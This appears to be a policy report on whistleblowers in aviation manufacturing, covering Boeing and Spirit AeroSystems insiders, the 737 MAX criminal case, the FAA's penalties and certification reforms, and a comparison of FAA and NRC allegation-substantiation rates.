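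In a letter published with the committee's announcement, *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), its chair, Maria Cantwell, asked the FAA to review the whistleblowers' concerns. The FAA replied that it took all such allegations seriously. Boeing said that employees could report concerns anonymously and were protected from retaliation, according to FLYING's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*. The whistleblowers' accounts had already helped shape an aircraft certification law that Congress passed in December 2020.

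### Spirit's inspectors and the door plug

Spirit AeroSystems built 737 fuselages in Wichita, Kansas, and sent them to Renton. Paredes inspected them at the end of Spirit's line and said he often found dozens of defects in one fuselage and sometimes as many as 200. In February 2022 his managers asked him to speed up by being less specific about where the defects were. He objected in writing that this was unethical and lost his position as a team leader. After he complained to human resources, Spirit restored the position with back pay. He left that summer and took his account to CBS News in May 2024.

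In October 2022 Dean, a quality auditor at the same factory, found incorrectly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, which seals the rear of the cabin, and told his managers. Spirit fired him in April 2023, saying he had missed a different defect, in the fittings that attach the tail fin. Dean believed Spirit was making him a scapegoat. Boeing's disclosure of the bulkhead problem in August 2023 confirmed his technical finding but not his claim that Spirit had concealed it.

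Dean also complained to the FAA about misconduct by Spirit's quality managers. The agency replied that an FAA-approved safety program had handled his allegations appropriately and that privacy rules prevented it from giving details. This wording would fit a voluntary disclosure by Spirit, so Dean may have been right even if the FAA punished nobody. More than 90 percent of whistleblower complaints from 2020 to 2023 ended with no violation found, according to Walsh in *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints*. Dean died of an infection on April 30, 2024.

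Both men's accounts appeared in a lawsuit by Spirit's shareholders, which Spirit said it would fight. Boeing said a team of its own had long worked to find and repair defects in Spirit's fuselages, and that in 2024 it had begun inspecting the fuselages before they left Wichita.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Renton had opened the plug so that rivets could be repaired and had left out the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal. The accident resembled what Pierson had warned of in 2018, that tired workers would skip established procedures. But no insider is known to have reported a problem with that aircraft before it flew.

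### Salehpour, Mohawk and the 2024 Senate hearings

Salehpour's lawyers wrote to the FAA two weeks after the blowout. He was a quality engineer who had worked on the 787. Workers build the plane's body by joining large carbon-fiber sections, and they are supposed to fill any gap between sections wider than five thousandths of an inch. Salehpour alleged that crews instead pressed the sections together with excessive force, so that gaps seemed to vanish when they measured them. He feared this would wear out the joints early. He said Boeing moved him to the 777 after he complained, and that he saw workers there jumping on parts to align them.

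Boeing replied that the claims about the 787 were inaccurate. It said it had found no fatigue in a test airframe after 165,000 simulated flights, or in inspections of hundreds of older 787s. These results are strong evidence for the basic design, but somewhat weaker evidence about aircraft whose parts workers may have forced together, unless Boeing knows how they assembled the ones it tested and inspected.

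Some 787s certainly had gaps that were too wide. In December 2021, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation reported that Boeing had stopped delivering the model because of manufacturing defects, including gaps around doors. Salehpour claimed that the later repairs and shortcuts were also unsafe. The FAA investigated, but it is unclear whether the agency confirmed any part of his claim.

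A less famous report from the 787 factory in South Carolina led to action faster. In spring 2024, an employee told a manager about an apparent irregularity in a required test where the wings join the body. Boeing found that several people had recorded the test as complete without doing it, and it informed the FAA, which opened an investigation. Like the technician in the NRC valve example, the employee had a specific test and a record to compare it with. Salehpour's allegation was harder to check and far more expensive to concede because it concerned Boeing's engineering judgement across a whole fleet.

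Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, called Salehpour, Pierson and Jacobsen to testify on April 17. Salehpour said managers had ignored him and told him to shut up. Pierson accused Boeing of a cover-up over the missing door-plug records and said he had passed records to the FBI. The public heard a detailed account from a current employee, but senators could not establish whether the joints were dangerous.

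Before a second hearing on June 18, the subcommittee published allegations by Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton. Mohawk said that the factory had lost track of hundreds of defective 737 parts and that some had probably ended up in finished aircraft. He also alleged that Boeing hid parts stored outdoors from FAA inspectors by moving them before an inspection in June 2023. The first claim resembles Barnett's case, in which the FAA had confirmed that parts were lost. The second is more serious, because it would mean that Boeing deliberately misled the FAA. Boeing said it had only just received the document and was reviewing it. It is unclear what the FAA concluded.

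At the June hearing, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, conceded that the company had retaliated against people who spoke up. He had been one of the directors who received Pierson's letters in 2019.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, by concealing that MCAS could now act at low speed. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with its terms. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal fine of $243.6 million.

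This first step depended mainly on Boeing's own emails and chat messages. In one chat from November 2016, Forkner told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave the chat to prosecutors in February 2019, the month before the second crash, but did not give it to the FAA until October. Pierson told the House that Justice Department investigators had also interviewed him. His evidence was about the factory, however, and had little to do with the charge. The agreement described the misconduct as neither pervasive nor the work of senior management, so it left out the kind of management decisions that Ewbank and Pierson had complained about. Prosecutors also charged Forkner, but a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

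The agreement was due to expire on January 7, 2024, two days after the door plug blew out. On May 14 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached it by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing said it had complied. The department described the breach in general terms, so it is hard to tell how much the insiders' allegations influenced its decision. Pierson's records and the April hearing may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the blowout mattered more, since several of the insiders had already been complaining for years.

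In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million fine and accept an independent monitor for three years. Some of the victims' families called the deal too lenient. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it that December. His objections, which did not depend on what whistleblowers had reported, were that the deal gave the court too little say over the monitor and made diversity a consideration in choosing one.

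The Justice Department then stopped seeking a conviction. Under a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, Boeing again admitted the conspiracy and committed more than $1.1 billion. This covered the second fine, as well as $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety, quality and compliance work. A consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He doubted that the dismissal served the public interest but concluded that he could not force prosecutors to continue. Victims' relatives challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court, and the status of that challenge is unclear.

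Insiders were therefore most useful to Congress, which could investigate any decision that seemed unsafe. Prosecutors needed proof that particular people had deceived the FAA, and Boeing pilots' messages about MCAS were much better evidence of that than a colleague's account of schedule pressure.

### The $3.1 million penalty

The FAA's own sanction came from the period around the blowout. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines, which Boeing paid in full in January 2026. The payment became public only in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The fines covered:

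- hundreds of quality system violations at Renton and at Spirit's Wichita factory from September 2023 through February 2024;
- actions connected with the door-plug accident;
- two aircraft that Boeing presented for FAA approval although they were not airworthy;
- interference with the independence of safety officials.

In the interference case, a member of the delegated unit decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and a Boeing employee then pressed the member to sign off on it so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. It is unclear whether the FAA learned of this from the unit member, an inspection or someone else. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents had described the same kind of pressure.

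The Wichita findings make Dean's and Paredes's descriptions of Spirit more believable, but the violations occurred after both men had left. The penalty did not cover Salehpour's allegations about the 787 and 777, and the FAA's public summary does not mention the missing parts that Mohawk described.

The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority in fining Boeing $3.1 million, as Ryan reported in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026). The amount was little more than 1 percent of Boeing's first criminal fine, and Blumenthal called it a cost of doing business. The FAA's cap on 737 MAX production probably had more effect. The agency imposed the cap after the blowout and did not lift it until October 2025. Pierson had asked Boeing to pause production of the plane in 2018.

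## Changes to aviation law and practice after the 737 MAX crashes

Several members of Boeing's delegated unit had learned of weaknesses in MCAS years before the crashes, and not all of them broke FAA rules by keeping quiet. Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers' employees, according to Elias's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), which kept delegation but tried to make sure that what those employees know reaches the FAA. An earlier House bill had aimed for strong safety cultures at both the FAA and the manufacturers, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-579*.

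### What manufacturers must disclose

Boeing had no obligation to tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow response to MCAS in the 2012 simulator session. Under the act, a company that seeks or holds approval for an airliner's design must give the FAA "safety critical information", including:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can operate critical flight controls or change the aircraft's path or speed without a command from the pilots;
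- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling problem that would break FAA rules without software to correct it;
- the safety assessments of these systems.

MCAS clearly fits the first description. The company must also report discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what it has told the FAA, so Boeing could not lawfully withhold a change like the 2016 MCAS redesign from the FAA today. Pilots' manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do when they fail. Congress also told the FAA to make companies list every new system and planned change in a single document when they apply to modify an approved design. That would make it harder to present a new system as a small addition to an old one, as Boeing planned to do with MCAS in 2013.

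A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and the FAA must consider how long the company withheld the information. If someone acting for the company knowingly makes a false statement on these subjects, the FAA must revoke any airline transport pilot certificate that person holds. Revocation is a serious threat to a company's technical pilots, who often deal with the FAA on training.

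An honest mistake can violate the NRC's section 50.9, whereas the aviation fine requires proof that the company knew, which an insider may struggle to provide. But the list gives engineers something definite to check. An engineer who sees that the FAA still has last year's description of a redesigned system can report this without proving that the new design is dangerous.

### Pressure on delegated employees

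The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a delegated unit member's work for the FAA, and the supervisor can be personally fined. Interference includes harassing, berating or threatening the member, and assigning other duties that conflict with that work. This provision addresses the pressure that unit members described in Boeing's 2016 survey.

Apart from conflicting duties, the definition covers only "blatant or egregious" statements or behavior. A manager who shouts at a unit member may break the law, but one who quietly stops recommending the member for promotion may not. In the second case, the member would have to rely on the law against retaliation.

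Unit members must promptly report interference to an office inside their own company, which investigates and sends its results to the FAA. This has the same weakness as an NRC request for information: the accused company produces the first account of what happened. However, the act forbids the company and the FAA to stop unit members from talking to FAA staff, so a member who distrusts the company's office can contact the agency directly.

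Congress also wanted FAA staff to know these employees better. The agency must approve each new unit member involved in aircraft design, assign its own specialists to advise members at the largest manufacturers, and audit every delegated unit at least once every seven years. Except for routine tasks, it must also check the company's assumptions about how people will react before it delegates safety findings on a critical design feature. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds turned out to be crucial with MCAS.

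These provisions might have helped the unit member who raised concerns about false sensor readings in 2016. An FAA adviser would have been an obvious person to ask, and talking to one would have felt less like making an accusation than filing a hotline report would. But the act gives members a right to speak to the FAA but no general duty to do so, so someone whose colleagues had talked them out of a concern could still decide not to call.

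The fines Boeing paid in January 2026 covered a case of interference, but it is unclear whether the FAA also fined the employee who pressured the unit member to sign.

### Retaliation against manufacturers' workers

The *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (AIR21) originally protected employees of airlines and their contractors. A Boeing worker was protected only if Boeing counted as an airline's contractor, which depended on its relationship with the airline. The 2020 act extended AIR21 to holders of design and production certificates and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The law therefore covered suppliers like Spirit when Joshua Dean and Santiago Paredes raised their concerns there in 2022.

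The law protects reports of violations, so an engineer who considers a design legal but dangerous has weaker protection. The new disclosure duties help because the engineer can often allege that the company failed to tell the FAA about the danger.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 let the FAA fine employers for retaliation. According to *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*, it did not create an award program like the one the Transportation Department runs for people who report car safety defects. An award could compensate a worker for a damaged career. But if it were a share of the fine, it might be small in aviation, where months of violations cost Boeing only $3.1 million.

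### Reporting inside the FAA

Some of the act's changes protect the FAA's own staff, who may also have to contradict their managers. The whistleblower ombudsman advises FAA employees, but not industry workers, on retaliation. The FAA told Congress that the ombudsman directed five of the first eight people who consulted it to the Office of Special Counsel, and that one case went to the FAA's Office of Professional Responsibility.

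Congress also ordered a confidential, non-punitive reporting program for the FAA's engineers and inspectors, and yearly surveys of its aviation safety staff through fiscal 2031. It banned paying FAA employees bonuses for meeting schedules or quotas for issuing certificates, because such bonuses would reward them for overlooking a late objection.

The act also limited the director of the Office of Audit and Evaluation to the duties listed in the statute, which are essentially to receive and assess disclosures, recommend action, and help with cases of retaliation against FAA staff. The limit addresses the risk that other work would distract a small whistleblower office. However, the office continued to work on outside audits in fiscal 2021, even though most of that year fell after the act became law.

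Another clause could work against industry workers. The statute requires the director to accept their complaints if their employer has no similar reporting process. The 2020 act specified that such a process must be part of a safety management system, but it also required the main aircraft manufacturers to set one up. Read literally, the law could end the office's duty to accept complaints from these companies' workers, and the limit on the director's duties might even bar it from accepting them. The FAA doesn't appear to read it this way, since it still invites manufacturers' employees to use its AIR21 program. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the exception.

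### Safety management systems for manufacturers

A safety management system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging their risks, deciding what to do, and checking whether the response worked. In 2015, the FAA issued a rule requiring airlines to have these systems, but the rule did not cover manufacturers. Senator Maria Cantwell's office criticized this omission in *Division V*, its summary of the 2020 act.

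Congress ordered the FAA to extend the requirement to companies that hold both the design and the production certificate for an aircraft or other aviation product. The final rule should have been ready by early 2023. The FAA published only its proposal that January and issued the rule in 2024. The act set these minimum requirements for employee reporting and safety policy:

- a confidential system through which employees can report hazards, concerns and incidents without fear of reprisal;
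- a summary of those reports for the FAA at least twice a year;
- a code of ethics which makes clear that safety is the company's highest priority.

The FAA must approve each company's system and regularly check that the company follows it. This goes further than the NRC's 1996 policy, which only encouraged a second reporting route.

The rule addresses the problem that Ed Pierson faced in 2018, when his emailed warning about the Renton factory stayed inside Boeing. Today a similar warning submitted through the confidential system should appear in a summary sent to the FAA. But if the company reduces the warning to one of 40 reports about "workload", the FAA may never learn that a senior manager wanted to stop the production line. The act also bars the FAA from releasing the summaries under public records law. This may encourage candor, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what workers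 reported with what the FAA did.

Boeing's history is a reason not to expect too much from requiring a formal safety management system. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it supported the idea but expected a formal system to add little safety and preferred voluntary adoption. In a 2015 settlement it promised to introduce one, and in 2020 the FAA accepted the system at Boeing's commercial aircraft business. Three years later, many Boeing employees could not explain what the system was for.

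### The expert panel on Boeing

That finding comes from the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* of February 2024. The 2020 act required an outside review of every company with a delegated unit for designing and building large passenger aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel should have started within 30 days of the act but did not meet until March 2023.

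Congress specified 24 seats:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Labor unions, for airline pilots, aircraft assembly and design workers, and FAA engineers and inspectors | 6 |
| FAA employees | 5 |
| Airline employees who run safety management systems | 4 |
| Other companies with delegated units | 4 |
| NASA | 2 |
| Independent aerospace engineers | 2 |
| A lawyer with expertise in delegation | 1 |

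The panel needed 10 votes to make a finding and 18 to make a recommendation, so no single group could pass either alone. It could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. It studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. One member explained to the Senate Commerce Committee that the panel had not been asked to investigate particular accidents.

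This is much broader evidence than any one whistleblower could provide, but panel members signed confidentiality agreements with Boeing, so the public cannot check the company documents. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more careful. The panel also rarely said how many people had described a problem, so its findings are good evidence that fear and confusion existed at Boeing, but not of how common they were.

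### Fear and confusion over reporting

Boeing made major changes to its safety reporting and management after the crashes. In 2019 it launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports about safety, quality and ethics, and its board set up a permanent safety committee. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the management of the delegated unit from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it gave the unit's members a dedicated ombudsperson.

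The panel found that employees did not understand which reporting system to use or when. They doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous, and those who did report often never learned the outcome. Most employees preferred to tell their manager. This may show that they trusted their managers, but managers did not consistently enter the concerns in the safety management system. The official summaries to the FAA could therefore miss much of what workers had reported.

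Managers who decided employees' pay, promotion and discipline could also end up investigating safety reports from their own part of the company. Some employees hesitated to report because they feared retaliation. The panel recommended a more independent investigation process and written records of concerns that workers raise informally with managers.

Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA already ran an Aviation Safety Action Program in Washington state, and the panel wanted one at every Boeing site. Such a program would let employees report safety concerns through a channel their own managers do not control, but it would not cover reports of deliberate falsification.

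The panel concluded that separating the delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not eliminated them. Boeing managers could still punish a unit member through salary decisions or furlough rankings. An engineer's ordinary supervisor also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Others officially had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones.

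The FAA contributed to the pressure on these employees. Interviewees described FAA managers making agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. FAA staff also asked unit members for information about suppliers and quality problems outside their delegated work. The panel told the FAA to stop pressing for this information. Its advice protects unit members from becoming informants against their employer, but FAA staff should still be free to listen when a member volunteers information.

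Boeing gave the panel no figures on whether its measures to protect the delegated unit worked. Product safety made up only about 4 percent of the executives' annual bonus for 2022. In August 2023 Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", although the act calls for a code of ethics that puts safety first. The change was odd when that requirement was still to come, though it does not necessarily mean that Boeing cared less about safety.

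Members of the panel testified before a Senate committee on April 17, 2024, the same day Sam Salehpour testified at a separate Senate hearing. In *Cantwell Stresses Boeing's Need to Strengthen Its Safety Management System* (2024), the committee's chair urged Boeing to listen to frontline workers.

### What surveys and report counts can show

The share of Boeing's unit members reporting a problem fell from 39 percent in a 2016 survey to 35 percent in a 2021 survey, but the questions differed, so the drop is very weak evidence that pressure on them has eased.

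As with allegations to the NRC, a rise in Speak Up reports could mean more trust or more problems. It could also mean that managers have started to record the concerns they hear. Similarly, the FAA may have had only ten manufacturing cases from fiscal 2022 because few workers had serious concerns, or because few knew they could go to the agency.

A more useful measure would be the share of defects found by inspectors that employees had already reported. If the share is high, workers are speaking up and the company is slow to act, whereas a low share means workers either did not notice the defects or did not report them.

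### Where the reforms stand in late 2026

The FAA has returned much of Boeing's authority, including final airworthiness approvals in July. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) called that step a significant milestone. Over the preceding year, the FAA had also raised its monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47, according to Funk. Unit members' independence therefore matters more now than when FAA inspectors checked every aircraft themselves.

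Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in Montreal in November that the company must stay close to factory workers to hear bad news as output rises, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). He said employees need to feel heard, respected and above all protected, and warned against relying only on dashboards and reports, the German trade site airliners.de reported in *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*. Ruhmann is probably right that difficult information appears on the factory floor first. But Boeing still needs to show with figures that people who provide it keep their pay, assignments and jobs.

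Several of the reforms came late, and others are incomplete or hard to verify:

| Requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety management rule for manufacturers by early 2023 | The FAA issued it in 2024 |
| Action on the panel's 53 recommendations | The FAA agreed with all of them by September 2024, but it is unclear how many are complete |
| FAA report to Congress, within a year of receiving the recommendations, on whether Boeing can safely do its delegated work | Unclear whether the FAA sent it |
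| Annual FAA whistleblower report, including the number of retaliation incidents | The latest on the FAA's public list dates from 2023 and omits the number, which the office said it could not provide |
| Director of the whistleblower office with a five-year term | The post was vacant in April 2026 |

Of the 53 recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The agency said it was tracking each one. The FAA could publish the results of this tracking without exposing any individual worker.

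Boeing's planned job cuts will test its protections. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5 percent of its commercial workforce, through attrition and layoffs, and will notify the affected workers in December. The expert panel had warned that managers could use furlough rankings to punish unit members. Boeing could reduce that risk by having someone outside the managers' reporting chain review any decision to lay off an employee who has recently refused to sign off or reported a hazard.

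## What audits and outcome figures show about the two programs

In December 2020, the month Congress passed the aircraft certification act, a Senate committee reported that the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation (OAE) did not necessarily conduct independent, objective or impartial investigations. The next month, the FAA Administrator asked the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA from outside the agency, to review OAE's practices.

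### The 2023 audit of the FAA's whistleblower office

The auditors checked whether the office followed professional standards when it investigated FAA employees' disclosures and whether it met the requirements of the 2020 act. They also checked whether it documented its sufficiency reviews of the hotline cases it sends to the FAA's operating divisions.

In its January report, the Department of Transportation OIG (2023) concluded that the office's investigative practices met the standards. But the office had no comprehensive written procedures, so new and experienced investigators could work quite differently without breaking any rule.

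The finding on sufficiency reviews is more serious because these reviews are the main safeguard when a division investigates a company whose work it has approved. The office had no method for tracking the reviews, and its reviewers had not kept the documents supporting their conclusions, so the FAA could not show that the reviews were consistent or of good quality. Without those documents, no one can check whether reviewers accepted bad investigations.

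The auditors also found that the FAA had only partly complied with the 2020 act, because the director of the office still had broader duties than the act lists. They made four recommendations about the act, the office's sufficiency reviews and its compliance with investigative standards. The FAA agreed with all four and gave completion dates. It is unclear whether the OIG has since closed them.

The auditors' three questions did not cover whether the FAA had reached the right answer in particular cases. An office can misjudge a repair even if it follows every standard for interviewing witnesses and keeping files.

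### When the accused reviewed the complaint

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Hotline Referrals* (1998) examines individual cases in more detail. It covers 52 of the 2,088 referrals that the FAA handled between October 1996 and June 1998, which came from the OIG's hotline and one the FAA ran for its own employees. Thirty-nine of the 52 concerned administrative matters, and the other 13 concerned alleged fraud, waste or abuse.

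The auditors found faults in six cases, or 12 percent of the sample. All six were among the 13 sampled cases that alleged fraud, waste or abuse, so the FAA had apparently mishandled nearly half of that group. The auditors picked the sample by judgement rather than at random, so neither proportion can be applied to all 2,088 cases.

In three of the six reviews, the reviewer was not independent. Two officials reviewed allegations against themselves, and a third reviewer was the accused person's supervisor and had approved the actions at issue. None of these three reviews was thorough, and the FAA called all three allegations unsubstantiated. A fourth review was independent but not thorough. In one of these four reviews, an official was accused of misusing funds and falsifying budget requirements. The FAA said the allegations were false because the office had returned money at the end of the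 year, but the file contained no sign that anyone had investigated.

In the other two faulty cases, the FAA confirmed the allegation but did nothing about it. In one, an employee had abused sick leave with managers' improper approval.

The OIG recommended independent reviewers, written guidance and a procedure for following up confirmed allegations, and the FAA generally agreed. The FAA's 2022 hotline order has rules on all three. Yet 25 years after the first audit, the OIG again found missing documentation, this time in the office that checks the investigators.

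### The audit of manufacturer oversight opened in 2026

In November 2026 the OIG announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The auditors will examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers, according to airliners.de's *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026). They will also look at how the FAA checks the quality systems that manufacturers use to monitor suppliers in the United States and abroad. The OIG cited several reports of weaknesses in the FAA's oversight and in Boeing's production controls. It also cited the January 2024 door-plug blowout, Focal News reported.

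The audit is about the FAA's oversight of manufacturing, not its whistleblower office. But Joshua Dean and Santiago Paredes had described failures at Spirit, one such supplier, before the blowout. The auditors could test the new risk method by entering what the two men reported and checking whether it would have led the FAA to inspect Spirit sooner.

### Reviews of allegation handling by the NRC and the states

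In reviewing Millstone and Peach Bottom, the NRC inspector general started each time from a known problem and traced what staff had done about the warnings. Such reviews can explain how an agency overlooks a true allegation, but to learn how often this happens, reviewers need to sample cases without knowing in advance which ones went wrong.

Thirty-nine states have agreements to regulate certain radioactive materials themselves, and they handle the related allegations. The NRC and its state partners review similar samples of these states' casework. In 2024, review teams assessed 13 of the state programs and read the casework for 85 of the 182 allegations those programs had received in a year. The NRC reported that the teams concluded the states had consistently responded promptly and appropriately and had adequately protected people's identities.

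The sample is large, covering nearly half of the cases. However, a reviewer can more easily confirm from a file that the state replied on time than that its inspector was right about a leaking source. The reviewers also came from the NRC and other state programs, so they were judging work much like their own.

### How many allegations the NRC substantiates

The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, users of nuclear materials and their suppliers in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. Over five years, it substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of concerns about materials. The reactor rate ranged from 18 to 26 percent and was lowest in 2024. The materials rate reached 56 percent in 2023 and fell to 39 percent in 2024, though some of that year's concerns were still open.

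One likely reason for the gap between reactors and materials is that some materials concerns are easy to check. In several recent years, many came from people who had noticed radioactive consumer products, such as gunsights, for sale online. Distributors of these products need a specific NRC licence, and the NRC can look up whether they have one. The largest category of reactor concerns in 2024 was discrimination, which is harder to check because it usually depends on a manager's motives.

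The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* page lists substantiated allegations separately from those that also led to regulatory action. *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists about 140 allegations about operating reactor sites, received from January 2020 to November 2024, in which the agency had substantiated at least one concern. *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists 32 for the same period that also led to action, such as a violation, an order or a chilling effect letter. So fewer than one in four substantiated allegations led to action. The number of separate actions may be smaller than 32, because several allegations about the same matter can lead to a single action.

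Newer data are less reliable on this point. The June 2026 edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists only three such allegations received since January 2022. The earlier edition lists five from 2023 at the River Bend plant in Louisiana alone, but the new one omits that plant. The NRC does not explain the difference in either table. It may have changed how it counts allegations or left cases out.

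The newer counts of substantiated allegations are easier to reconcile with the old ones. The May 2026 edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists 30 for allegations received in 2022, 50 for 2023, 23 for 2024 and 24 for 2025. The counts for recent years may still rise as the NRC finishes more cases. At Saint Lucie, for example, the count for 2024 rose from three in the first edition to seven in the second. About 80 allegations about operating reactor sites were still open in June 2026, according to the NRC.

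### The 728 complaints to the FAA

Malone analyzed the FAA's reports to Congress for the Seattle Times and counted 728 safety complaints from 2020 through 2023 (*Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*). The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding, and 8.5 percent led to a finding of a violation.

Malone also wrote that more than 90 percent of the complaints "ended with no violation found". This is too strong if the figure is simply everything outside the 8.5 percent, because it then includes complaints that the FAA never investigated and others that it had not finished investigating. The FAA report for fiscal 2022 shows how much this matters. When the FAA compiled it, 15 disclosures had led to a violation finding and 22 had ended without one. The FAA was still investigating 25 and reviewing the reports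 on seven more, and a voluntary disclosure program was handling another. The same 15 violations produce three very different rates:

| Disclosures counted, fiscal 2022 | Number | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| All received | 154 | 10% |
| Referred for investigation | 70 | 21% |
| Ended as "violation" or "no violation" | 37 | 41% |

The first rate is the closest to Malone's method. A worker can use it to estimate the chance that a report will lead to a confirmed violation within a year or so. The third is better for judging how investigations turn out, although the cases that finish early may be the simple ones.

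The 41 percent may count one problem four times, because four of the 15 violations came from the four similar disclosures that FAA employees made about a passenger airline in February 2022. Counting those disclosures as one case would give violations in 12 of 34 finished cases, or 35 percent.

Walsh reported that the FAA objected, saying it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed. The FAA may investigate the disclosures that the whistleblower program moves to the hotline, which could explain the disagreement. The annual report does not give the violation rate for those cases.

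The FAA and its critics also disagree about the office's independence. Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project who represents whistleblowers, told Malone that the Administrator has the final word on investigations and that the agency's lawyers review the rulings. Ian Gregor, an FAA spokesperson, replied that the law forbids the Administrator to block an investigation. He added that the program had become more independent since it left the chief lawyer's office in 2012 and had recently adopted the professional standards that federal inspectors general follow. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an Administrator who cannot stop an investigation may still be able to reject its conclusions.

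Newer figures could help settle the argument, but the FAA has listed no whistleblower report for the period after the door-plug blowout, when Boeing's workers and the press paid much more attention to the program.

### Why the two rates cannot be compared

The agencies count different things, so the NRC's 22 percent and the FAA's 8.5 percent do not show that the NRC takes insiders more seriously than the FAA does.

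The NRC's 22 percent refers to individual concerns. If a technician reports a missed valve test, a forged signature and an unfair dismissal, and the NRC confirms only the missed test, it has substantiated one of three concerns. But its tables of substantiated allegations count the whole report as one substantiated allegation. The FAA normally gives one result per disclosure, so it would count an equally mixed report from a mechanic as a single violation. Even the NRC switches between allegations and concerns when it discusses its rates in its annual report.

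The agencies also apply different tests. The NRC counts a concern as substantiated when it is true, while the FAA's published results depend on whether someone violated a regulation, order or standard. If the NRC substantiates about 22 percent of reactor allegations, and fewer than a quarter of those lead to regulatory action, then about 5 percent of all reactor allegations lead to action. This rough estimate is lower than the FAA's 8.5 percent, but it doesn't mean the FAA is the tougher regulator either.

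Companies may apply a third test, which is whether a concern affected the safety of aircraft. After Sam Mohawk alleged that Boeing had lost track of defective 737 parts, the company investigated twice and found no evidence that anyone had installed them. It concluded that none of Mohawk's concerns affected aircraft safety, but still called his disclosure useful. The FAA could accept Boeing's findings and still find a violation, because a manufacturer has to keep track of defective parts whether or not they reach an aircraft. The agency found a violation of this kind in John Barnett's case.

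The two programs also receive reports from different people. The NRC accepts allegations from the public, and in 2024 company managers acting in their official capacity raised 48 percent of its wrongdoing concerns. A manager who reports a suspected forgery may already have compared the signature with the shift records, so these concerns are probably easier to substantiate than an anonymous tip. The FAA's whistleblower figures cover disclosures by its own employees and industry workers, while companies normally report their own violations through a separate program. Including the companies' reports could raise the FAA's substantiation rate without changing the outcome for a mechanic who reports a concern.

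Screening disclosures before investigation can change the substantiation rate even more. The Office of Special Counsel received 178 disclosures from FAA staff after 2007, of which 89 concerned aviation safety. It referred 44 to the Transportation Department for investigation, and the department substantiated 39 of them at least in part, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs To Heed Whistleblowers*. That 89 percent rate is about ten times the one in the Seattle Times. Part of the gap probably exists because an FAA inspector can often see records that an airline mechanic cannot. But the rate also excludes many weaker or less relevant disclosures that the Special Counsel had set aside.

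### What a low rate can mean

If an agency substantiates 20 of the 100 allegations it receives, it may have found every true allegation, or it may have missed another 20 that were also true. The published rate is 20 percent in both cases, so readers can't use it to judge how carefully the agency investigates.

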